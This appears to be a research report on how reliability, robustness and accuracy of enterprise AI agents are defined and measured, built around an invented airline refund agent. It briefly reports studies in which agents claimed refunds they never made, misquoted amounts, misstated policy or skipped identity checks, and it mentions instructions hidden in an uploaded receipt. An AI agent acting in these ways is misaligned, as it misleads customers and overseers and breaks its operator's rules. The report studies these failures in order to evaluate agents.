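# Reliability and robustness of enterprise AI agents, and how they differ from static correctness

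## What correctness, accuracy, reliability and robustness mean

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it carries out tasks over several steps by calling tools. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change code and manage databases, and they need to judge whether an agent is fit for such work before handing it over. Static correctness means that the agent gave the required result in a test with fixed inputs and an unchanging environment, which shows only that it was right in that case at that time. Accuracy is the share of test tasks that the agent completes successfully. Reliability is the probability that the agent performs as required, without failure, over a stated period or number of tasks and under stated conditions. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from the baseline, for instance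 when a customer rewords a request or a database responds late.

Even the word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that makes a single tool call and one that works towards a goal over many steps can both be called agents, but they need different tests. The definition above covers only systems that use tools over several steps.

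### The refund agent

The example below is an agent that handles refund requests for an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, uses a similar agent to illustrate its measures. This example builds on that one and adds some invented details.

The language model reads the customer's messages and chooses the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that passes it instructions, offers it tools, and handles errors and retries. The tools let the agent look up a booking, read the fare conditions, pay a refund or hand the case to a supervisor. The agent's environment is everything it reads from or acts on (the customer database, the payment interface, the policy document, the customers themselves). A run is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes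 in a run.

A written policy limits what the agent may do. For example, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's agent must verify the caller's identity before opening an account, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. Such rules, along with the power to alter shared records and spend the company's money, make the setting an enterprise one. A mistake can therefore affect the company's accounts or lead to a dispute with a customer.

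Air Canada learned this from a much simpler system, in a case that Rabanser and colleagues retell. A customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered it to pay damages. The airline was liable for one wrong answer, however many other customers the chatbot had advised correctly. The chatbot only gave information, whereas the refund agent would also move the money.

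### One request, put in four ways

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" The ticket cost $320 and the fare is refundable. The only right result under the policy is for the agent to verify the customer's identity, pay $320 once and mark the booking as refunded.

If a tester gives an agent a request once and the agent does exactly what was asked, that run is correct. The tester has learned that the agent can produce the required result, but very little about how often it will.

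Next, the tester submits the same request five times, restoring the database to its original state before each run. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, the agent approves the refund three times and denies it twice. The repeated runs measure consistency, which is how similar runs of the same task are in outcome, trajectory and cost. Two customers with identical claims could get opposite answers from this agent, and the airline would have to explain why. The runs also give a first estimate of the success rate on this request, 60%, but with only five runs, a 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 15% to about 95%.

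The tester then rewords the request: "My trip is off. Please send back what I paid for 12345." This is a perturbation, a deliberate change that should not alter the right outcome, and it tests the agent's robustness to wording. Suppose the agent refuses. The new wording may not be the cause, because the same agent refused two times in five with the original wording. Robustness is measured against a baseline, and a single run is a poor baseline, so the tester has to run both versions repeatedly to separate the effect of the wording from the agent's ordinary variation.

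Finally, the tester restores the original wording and makes the booking lookup time out, a technique called fault injection. Rabanser and colleagues describe how two research agents might react when a search service fails. A robust agent retries, tries another source, and notes in its report what it could not reach, while a brittle one mistakes the error for an answer and reports that there are no results. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it told the customer that no such booking exists. A timeout in the payment tool is worse, because the payment may have gone through before the connection dropped, and an agent that retries without checking would then pay the customer twice.

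None of this measures accuracy, which requires many different tasks, or reliability. To measure reliability, the tester would also need to know the operational profile, meaning the kinds of requests the agent will receive in use and how often each occurs. The tester would then have to specify how many requests or weeks the agent must go without failing.

### What the standards mean by the words

Engineers settled much of this vocabulary long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms meant to cover everything from logic gates to networks with human operators. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. The service is correct when it implements the system's function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. This can happen because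 the service does not comply with the specification or because the specification describes the function badly. For example, if the airline's policy document omits flights that the airline itself cancelled, the agent can follow the document exactly and still fail by refusing a passenger whom the airline meant to compensate.

In the same taxonomy, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure occurs only when the error reaches the user. When the booking database times out, its failure becomes an external fault for the refund agent. If the agent's working notes then wrongly read "no booking found", that entry is an error. If the agent retries the lookup and corrects the notes before it answers, the customer never sees a failure.

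Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service". It is one attribute of dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. They treat robustness as a secondary attribute that refines these primary ones, and define it as "dependability with respect to external faults". They add that readers should interpret all these attributes in a relative, probabilistic sense, because faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally reliable.

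For AI systems, a common reference is the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its chapters, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international vocabulary standard. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", and robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Accuracy is the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. NIST is revising the framework, so these wordings may change.

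The two vocabularies are closer on reliability than on robustness. Both tie reliability to correct performance over time, and the ISO/IEC definition explicitly adds the operating conditions. A timeout is an external fault, so surviving it counts as robustness under either definition. A customer's unusually phrased request is not a fault, so the rewording test fits the ISO/IEC definition of robustness but does not clearly fit the 2004 one. NIST defines robustness more broadly still, to include uses that nobody anticipated, and says a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings.

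The ISO/IEC definition of accuracy comes from measurement, where a result can be close to the true value or far from it. An agent's result, such as a refund, is usually either right or wrong, so its accuracy is the share of tasks that end in the required result. NIST advises pairing any accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, because the figure depends on the tasks tested.

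ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, extends an older model for software in general and modifies its definition of functional correctness. The reason, as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, is that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". In practice, this means asking how often and under what circumstances an agent is correct.

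### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these qualities legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, as it stood in April 2026, developers of high-risk AI systems must design them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Reliability is not one of the three listed qualities, but the requirement to perform consistently comes closest to it.

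The Act sets separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For accuracy, the instructions that accompany the system must state its accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. For a refund agent, these would include an honest customer's oddly worded request and a timeout. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. Cybersecurity concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, such as a fraudster who hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded receipt. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction and leave deliberate attacks out of their study.

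The Act sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* guidance notes that the Act does not clearly define those three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. For now, companies will have to set their own thresholds for sufficient robustness.

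It also has more time to do so than the legislature first planned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They were postponed by an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I. An airline would still have to check whether its refund agent falls under those annexes, since Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

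### How the four properties come apart

The four terms describe different things. Correctness applies to a single case, where someone decides whether one run passes by comparing it with the specification. Accuracy applies to a set of cases, so it changes when the set changes, even if the agent stays the same. For example, adding more easy cancellations to the test raises the score.

Reliability belongs to an agent together with a set of conditions and a length of exposure. Write R(n) for the probability that the agent handles n requests without a failure under the stated conditions. If each request succeeds with probability p, and one request's outcome has no influence on the next, then

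R(n) = pⁿ.

An agent with p = 0.98 is very likely to succeed on a single request, but its chance of getting through 100 requests without a failure is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With p = 0.999, the chance is about 90%. This formula doesn't hold when failures cluster, as they often do in practice, for example when a database outage hits many requests at once. Even then, the success rate per request and the chance of a day without failures are different quantities.

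Robustness compares an agent's performance under changed conditions with its baseline performance. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as accuracy under the changed condition divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests scores 0.75. The score doesn't show how high the baseline accuracy was.

An agent can therefore have one of these properties and lack the others. The three refund agents below and their figures are invented. Each agent is run on the same varied test set, first in its original wording and then reworded.

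| Agent | Accuracy | Chance of 100 requests without failure, in its stated conditions of use | Accuracy after rewording | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, receives all requests | 98% | 13% | 59% | 0.60 |
| Specialist, receives only simple cancellations through a fixed web form | 60% | close to 100% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Refuser, receives all requests and denies each one | 30% | practically 0% | 30% | 1.00 |

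The generalist is accurate, but an airline that needs a day without mistakes cannot count on it, and it loses much of its accuracy when the wording changes. The specialist fails two in five test tasks, but the airline never sends it those tasks and the web form keeps the wording constant, so it is highly reliable within those narrow conditions. Rabanser and colleagues likewise observe that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its envelope. The refuser denies every request however it is worded, which makes it perfectly robust but useless, and it is right only on the 30% of test requests that should be refused. Each of the three can also pass a one-off test, and the refuser does so if the customer has a non-refundable ticket.

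These properties sometimes conflict, as NIST notes of accuracy and robustness. A developer might raise the refund agent's score by writing instructions that depend on the exact order in which the database returns its fields. The agent would be more accurate, but only until a database update changed that order.

### Whether robustness is a part of reliability

NIST defines robustness as a property separate from reliability, while Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are consistency, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (which they define as a limit on how severe the agent's failures are).

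The standards themselves differ on whether robustness is part of reliability, so the disagreement is not simply between them and Princeton. The vocabulary that NIST quotes defines reliability and robustness separately, but ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024*, a companion document on evaluating AI systems, also lists robustness under reliability, along with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Because fault tolerance is listed separately from robustness, a tester who followed the list might file the timeout under fault tolerance and the reworded request under robustness.

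Rabanser and colleagues defend their broad use of "reliability" with a survey of fields including aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, where they found the same four concerns under different names. They considered "dependability" as the umbrella term but rejected it, partly because it includes availability and maintainability, which depend more on the servers than on the agent's behaviour. They call their scheme a "working operationalization" rather than a redefinition. Prompted by reviewers, they considered a title that stressed measurement over definition, but kept the original mainly because other researchers were already citing it.

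Stating the conditions of use resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the booking lookup times out on 2% of requests, and the refund agent succeeds on 99% of requests when the lookup works and 50% when it does not. If the stated conditions include those timeouts, the overall success rate is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 98%. Handling timeouts is then part of performing as required, and to that extent robustness contributes to reliability. The robustness ratio is 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.51. That weakness lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point on an ordinary day, but when half the lookups time out, the rate falls to about 75%.

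An airline that looked only at the 98% would have no warning of the bad day, which is a good reason to report the two separately. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. They also advise users to examine the individual measures instead of relying on the overall score.

From here on, this report uses "reliability" in its narrow, classical sense, the probability of performing as required under stated conditions, and treats robustness as a separate property. It uses "reliability profile" for the wider set of measures that Rabanser and colleagues call reliability. As they point out, the narrow definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions, and an agent in use seldom has any of these.

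## Why fixed pass/fail tests cannot show how an agent will behave

A conventional software test gives a program a fixed input and compares its output with a predetermined answer. An airline might test its refund function by checking that it returns $200 for a $250 fare and a $50 cancellation fee. The tester assumes that the function will return $200 every time it gets those numbers, that $200 is the right answer, and that a pass today will hold until someone changes the code. The position paper *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) traces this practice to a deterministic model of computation, in which a correct program turns a specified input into a specified output.

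Ordinary software sometimes breaks these assumptions too. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the code, and they usually treat the flakiness as a defect to fix. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, see the same pattern in tests of agents. Rewriting an agent's test will not fix the problem, because the agent itself behaves differently from run to run.

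### Why the same request can end differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token it knows, and the software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw favours high scores. Suppose the refund agent has reached its decision, "approve" scores 2.0, "deny" scores 1.6, and no other token has a real chance. At a temperature of 1 the agent approves 60% of the time. At 0.5 it approves 69% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero the figure approaches 100%. The software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every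 time.

A model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make every run identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

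The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A token's score is calculated from many such sums.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in the batch, the chip splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, computing (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole requests, adding the numbers from left to right as a + b + c + d. The two totals can differ in their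 last digits, so an airline customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. LMSYS, which develops the serving software SGLang, adopted the same diagnosis in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs, but no single customer controls that set, so the outputs are unpredictable from the customer's side. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a popular alternative explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because the seed controls the draw and the scores can still shift.

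A rounding difference this small matters only where two tokens have almost equal scores. An agent writes so much text in a run that such near-ties are likely, and every later token then depends on the one chosen. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on 500 programming tasks. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs with about 31 tool calls each. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical attempts. At temperature zero, runs still diverged, but later. For one model with the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th.

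In one example, an agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more closely and solved the task. The trivial difference in wording plausibly led to a different tool call, then to different information and the opposite result, but a single pair of runs cannot prove that the wording caused the failure, since many later tokens also differed.

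Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent perform worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold. A tester who wants steadier results may therefore test a worse agent than the one customers will use. Some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature at all, so Rabanser and colleagues had to leave them at their providers' defaults. A tester may also be wrong about which temperature was used. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian reports that his logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had not specified one.

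### What deterministic inference can and cannot fix

Engineers can remove the effect of server load by keeping the order of additions the same regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Later measurements found larger slowdowns in some settings. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order methods cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their system keeps the faster methods and controls batch size instead, by processing each prompt alone and padding later batches to a constant size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the fixed-order approach. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic inference also slowed the ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by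 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define determinism for a fixed model on fixed hardware and software. The system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler get bit-for-bit identical scores and identical tokens at every position both reach. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying batch sizes, how the server split up prompts, and its reuse of stored calculations. vLLM's mode passed every comparison on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On another, Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of comparison. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 of its comparisons. They note that a mismatch shows numerical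 variation and is not necessarily a bug for the intended use.

So the technical problem looks solvable, though with drawbacks. An airline that solved it could replay a disputed refund exactly and find the step where the agent went wrong. Two customers who sent identical messages under the same conditions would also get the same answer.

The definition covers only identical prompts, which are rare in use because an agent's prompt at each step contains everything that has happened so far, including the customer's name, the booking number, perhaps today's date, and the result of each tool call. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes of hardware, low-level software and numerical format from their guarantee. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong output.

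Suppose a deterministic refund agent always approves "Can I get a refund for order #12345?" and always denies "Could I get a refund for order #12345?" A tester who repeats only the first wording will see approval every time. If half the customers write "could", those customers will all be wrongly refused. Repeating one request exposed the unreliability of the earlier, variable agent, but it cannot expose the same weakness in the deterministic agent, whose answers change only when the wording does.

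Evidence from real models suggests that the worry is justified. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and many models still performed worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Some of that loss may come from ordinary variation between runs, which setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate on its own. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted performance substantially.

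Some developers try to make agents more consistent by changing their scaffold. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a scaffold that forced the agent to use a single tool at each stage, checked its output and limited its retries. Across four combinations of model and task, reproducibility improved in one, worsened in two and did not detectably change in the fourth. After the researchers added a check that rejected badly formed plans before the agent called any tool, all four combinations became perfectly reproducible by their measures, and the agents completed more tasks. This result is useful to engineers, but it covers only four combinations and repeated runs of the same task.

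*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) rejects deterministic inference as a goal and argues that variability is valuable in itself. DeepSWE-preview scored better at the higher temperature, which gives this view some support in programming, where an automatic test can pick out a good attempt from several. The view is less appealing for refunds, because a customer gets one decision and can fairly complain if someone with the same claim gets a different one.

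### Several right answers, and wrong ones that look right

Every test needs a way to decide whether the result is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. A refund calculation can be checked against a single number, but an agent can tell a customer about the refund in many acceptable ways. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to a range of equally good responses. What counts as good may also depend on who is asking. Good replies will therefore fail a test that requires an exact match, but loosening the comparison too far will let bad ones pass.

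The same difficulty affects the trajectory. The refund agent may read the fare conditions before or after it looks up the payment method, but it must verify the customer's identity before it opens the account. If it pays $320 to the right person without verifying their identity, it has broken the policy, even though the customer is satisfied and the final records are right.

Khatchadourian shows that an agent can reach the same result on repeated runs while taking different steps. He compared runs on synthetic financial tasks, including one in which an agent investigates faulty data and decides whether to repair it, quarantine it or escalate it to a person. With Claude Sonnet 4, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in "quarantine", but only one called the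 tool for alerting a person. Some "quarantine" results may not reflect the agent's decision at all, because the test software entered "quarantine" by default when it could not find a decision in the output, and the logs do not show which entries were defaults.

A plausible result can also be wrong in several ways at once. In August 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks published its own account of a healthcare analytics system that it had worked on, in which insurance analysts asked questions in plain language and an agent turned them into database queries. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure who belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public health insurance programme. The agent returned a figure that looked reasonable. The reviewer found three errors in it:

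- The figure included patients in Original Medicare, the government-run form.
- The list of diagnosis codes was out of date and omitted newly added codes for heart failure.
- The period began a year too early.

The system's end-to-end evaluation had missed all three, because the query ran and the number looked plausible. Thoughtworks traced the errors partly to stale medical definitions and missing labels in the layer that gives the data its business meaning, which different teams owned. Thoughtworks does not name the client or say how often such errors occurred, and it uses the account to promote its own method, so the account is best read as an illustration, though the mechanism is believable. To catch the errors with a fixed answer, someone would have had to calculate the correct rate by hand and recalculate it whenever the diagnosis codes or patient records changed.

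Fixed tests can also contain errors. In the benchmark τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers and change records in a simulated company database. Rabanser and colleagues report that another team found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser's team therefore used only the other 26, and the agents' accuracy rose significantly. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A company that writes its own tests for a refund agent has no obvious reason to expect fewer errors.

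### Why passes in a frozen environment do not carry over

An agent's results can change while its code stays the same, so a past pass may no longer hold, even if the tester had a perfect oracle and ran the test hundreds of times. Alenezi notes that the provider may update the model, the mix of incoming requests may shift, and the right answer to a request may change, as it would if the airline extended its refund period. Rabanser and colleagues add that companies migrate databases, change the formats their systems use to exchange data, and update the tools that agents call.

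Most agent tests keep the environment fixed by design. The tester restores the same database before each run, offers the same tools and sends the same messages. If 300 independent runs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate in that environment is below about 1%. But an airline using the agent also needs to know the failure rate after a database migration, or on a day when the booking lookup keeps timing out. Runs in the fixed environment don't measure that second rate, so they can't show how much either change affects the agent's reliability.

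Two refund agents might behave identically as long as the lookup works, but when it times out, one retries and the other tells the customer that no booking exists. If the lookup never times out during the test, both agents pass all 300 runs. They would also pass 30,000, and the tester would still have no grounds for choosing between them. More passes reduce uncertainty only about how the agents behave in the frozen test environment. To measure the effect of a change in that environment, the tester has to make the change.

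A fixed test can weed out incompetent agents, since an agent that cannot process a simple refund under ideal conditions is unlikely to manage it when the database is slow. But the test cannot rank the agents that pass by how well they cope with change. Rabanser and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a single accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment reveals nothing about whether the agent would succeed tomorrow, with a reworded request, or on altered infrastructure.

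The same logic applies to conventional software, where fixed tests have worked well partly because programmers can also read the code. If the refund function takes only a fare and a fee, the customer's choice of words cannot affect it, and a programmer who knows this can draw a general conclusion from a few tests. Nobody can reliably tell from a language model's billions of numerical weights which details of a message will affect its decision. Programmers have also never relied on fixed tests alone. They have long made services fail on purpose to see how the rest of a system responds, and Huo and colleagues recommend doing the same with agents. Agent developers seem to do little of this so far. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those dealt with security.

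Freezing the environment is still the right choice when a tester wants to know where variation comes from. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an email service and a weather lookup, that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Khatchadourian concludes that an evaluation must state which conditions it holds fixed, because testing an agent with live data measures something different from testing it with recorded responses. A recording also has no response to a request that wasn't made in the recorded run, so the tester needs a rule for handling new requests.

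### What fixed tests are still good for

Testing an agent under fixed conditions is a poor way to predict how it will cope with change, but fixed rules about what must never happen, or what must always be true at the end, remain useful. These rules work best on the ordinary software around the model. Alenezi argues that agents require a new kind of engineering, but also stresses that they depend on deterministic foundations such as reliable interfaces and secure infrastructure.

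Permissions are the clearest case. The airline could put its $500 limit on unsupervised refunds in the agent's instructions and run thousands of tests to estimate how often the agent follows it. Alternatively, it could build the limit into the payment tool and check that, without a supervisor's approval, the tool pays $500.00 and rejects $500.01. The limit then holds regardless of what the customer writes or how the agent reasons, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. The scaffold can likewise reject a tool call that lacks a booking number, and an ordinary function can subtract the cancellation fee from the fare; conventional tests work well for both.

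Thoughtworks proposes checks of this kind for each stage of the medical query. One confirms that "Medicare Advantage" becomes the correct filter in the database query, another that the start date is right, and a third that the list of heart-failure codes matches the approved version, with none missing or retired. Exact tests like these would have caught all three errors. However, Thoughtworks already knew about the errors when it chose these examples, and it gives no figures on how often such checks catch errors that nobody has seen yet.

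Fixed checks also work on the final state of a database, which τ-bench uses to score its agents. After a correct refund for order 12345, the records should show one payment of $320, a booking marked as refunded and no other changes. Any polite wording and any harmless order of steps can pass. A tester can apply the same check to every run, even when the request is reworded or a tool fails, so a fixed criterion can be used in a test with varying conditions.

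A check on the final database state covers only what the database records. An agent that skipped identity verification could leave the same final state as one that performed it, so the tester needs a separate check on the order of the tool calls. Wrong advice may leave no trace in the records. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer without changing any bookings, so a check on the final database state would have passed that conversation.

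## Stating what counts as failure, and under which conditions

To measure an agent's reliability, evaluators must first decide what counts as a failure, which requests the agent will receive (its operational profile) and what conditions it will work under. All three come from the classical definition of reliability, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes from the American National Standards Institute.

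Engineers also write operational profiles for ordinary software. *More reliable software faster and cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for practitioners, uses the example of a telephone product whose operations include entering a phone number and processing a fax call.

### Whether the definition fits agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that failure, profile and conditions are all ill-defined for agents. Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking outcome that breaks an unwritten rule. The profile is open-ended because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed distribution of requests over which to average a failure rate. The operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, data and users. The researchers conclude that the classical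 formula would rest on assumptions that don't hold, so they measure their wider reliability profile instead while the formal theory is still being developed.

Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, accepts most of these difficulties but concludes that they call for more careful modelling, not a new meaning of reliability. Reliability has always depended on use. Two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure because one of them keeps entering the inputs that trigger a fault. A reliability claim therefore has to specify the users and their conditions.

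The two positions are compatible when the deployment is narrow enough. Nobody could write a profile for an agent that browses the open web and accepts any task, but an airline can impose many of its refund agent's operating conditions instead of having to discover them. It can give the agent a handful of tools, restrict it to refunds in two languages, and send everything else to staff, although the agent then does less of the work.

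### Right results reached the wrong way

The definition of failure has to cover more than the final result. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, then examined the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those runs contained a violation that the benchmark had missed.

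Four of their checks compare what the agent did and said with the policy and the tool records. For the refund agent, they would work like this:

- Policy compliance: the agent fails if it opens an account before verifying the customer's identity.
- Policy faithfulness: it fails if it misstates the airline's rules, as Air Canada's chatbot did about bereavement fares.
- Execution consistency: it fails if it tells the customer that it has paid the refund but never called the payment tool.
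- Data faithfulness: it fails if it quotes a refund of $230 when the payment tool returned $320.

Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a direct question unanswered. An airline might not count an unanswered side question as a failure, which would lower its percentage. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. A manual analysis of 131 cases confirmed that the models fail in different ways, but also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring and accidental successes. The exact range is therefore uncertain, but the violations are common enough that an airline should check trajectories and messages as well as the database.

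### A specification for the refund agent

Zhao discusses a similar service, which answers billing questions but cannot act on accounts. One unit of assessment is a conversation that starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit. The assessor has to decide in advance which of these endings count as failures.

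The specification below does the same for the refund agent. The rules on identity, confirmation, privacy and the $500 limit come from Rabanser and colleagues' airline example. The other details and all the frequencies are invented.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation about one booking. The agent keeps no memory of earlier conversations. If the customer gives up, or the conversation passes 30 messages, it counts as a failure. |
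| End state when a refund is due | The agent makes one payment of the correct amount to the original card, marks the booking as refunded, changes nothing else and tells the customer the amount. |
| End state when no refund is due | The agent pays nothing, changes nothing and gives the reason that applies under the policy. |
| Forbidden actions | Opening an account before verifying identity; revealing another customer's data; changing a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation; paying more than $500 without a supervisor; misstating the policy; claiming an action that the agent has not taken. |
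| Permitted trajectories | Verify identity, open the booking, read the fare conditions, get confirmation, pay, update the booking. The agent may look up the payment method at any point after verification. After a payment timeout, it must check whether the money has left before trying again. It may make at most 15 tool calls. |
| Simple requests (90%) | Refundable ticket, 50%; non-refundable ticket, 25%; flight cancelled by the airline, 10%; anything other than a refund, 5%. |
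| Disputed requests (10%) | Plea for an exception, such as illness or bereavement, 6%; challenge to an earlier charge or refusal, 4%. |
| Languages | English, 84%; French, 15%; others, 1%. |
| Tool failures | The booking lookup times out on 2% of requests and the payment tool on 0.5%. If lookup timeouts pass 5% in any hour, the airline diverts requests to staff. |
| Handover to a person | Refund above $500; two failed identity checks; three failed lookups; a language other than English or French; a case that the policy does not cover; anything other than a refund; a customer who asks for a person. Any other handover counts as a failure. |

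Without the last rule, an agent could avoid failure by handing over every request, much as an agent that refuses everyone can look perfectly robust. The category "anything other than a refund" makes the profile complete, because it lets the airline state what the agent must do with a strange message without listing every one it might get. The 5% timeout cut-off similarly makes the operating conditions complete. A reliability figure measured under this specification applies below the cut-off, and above it the agent is no longer supposed to be working.

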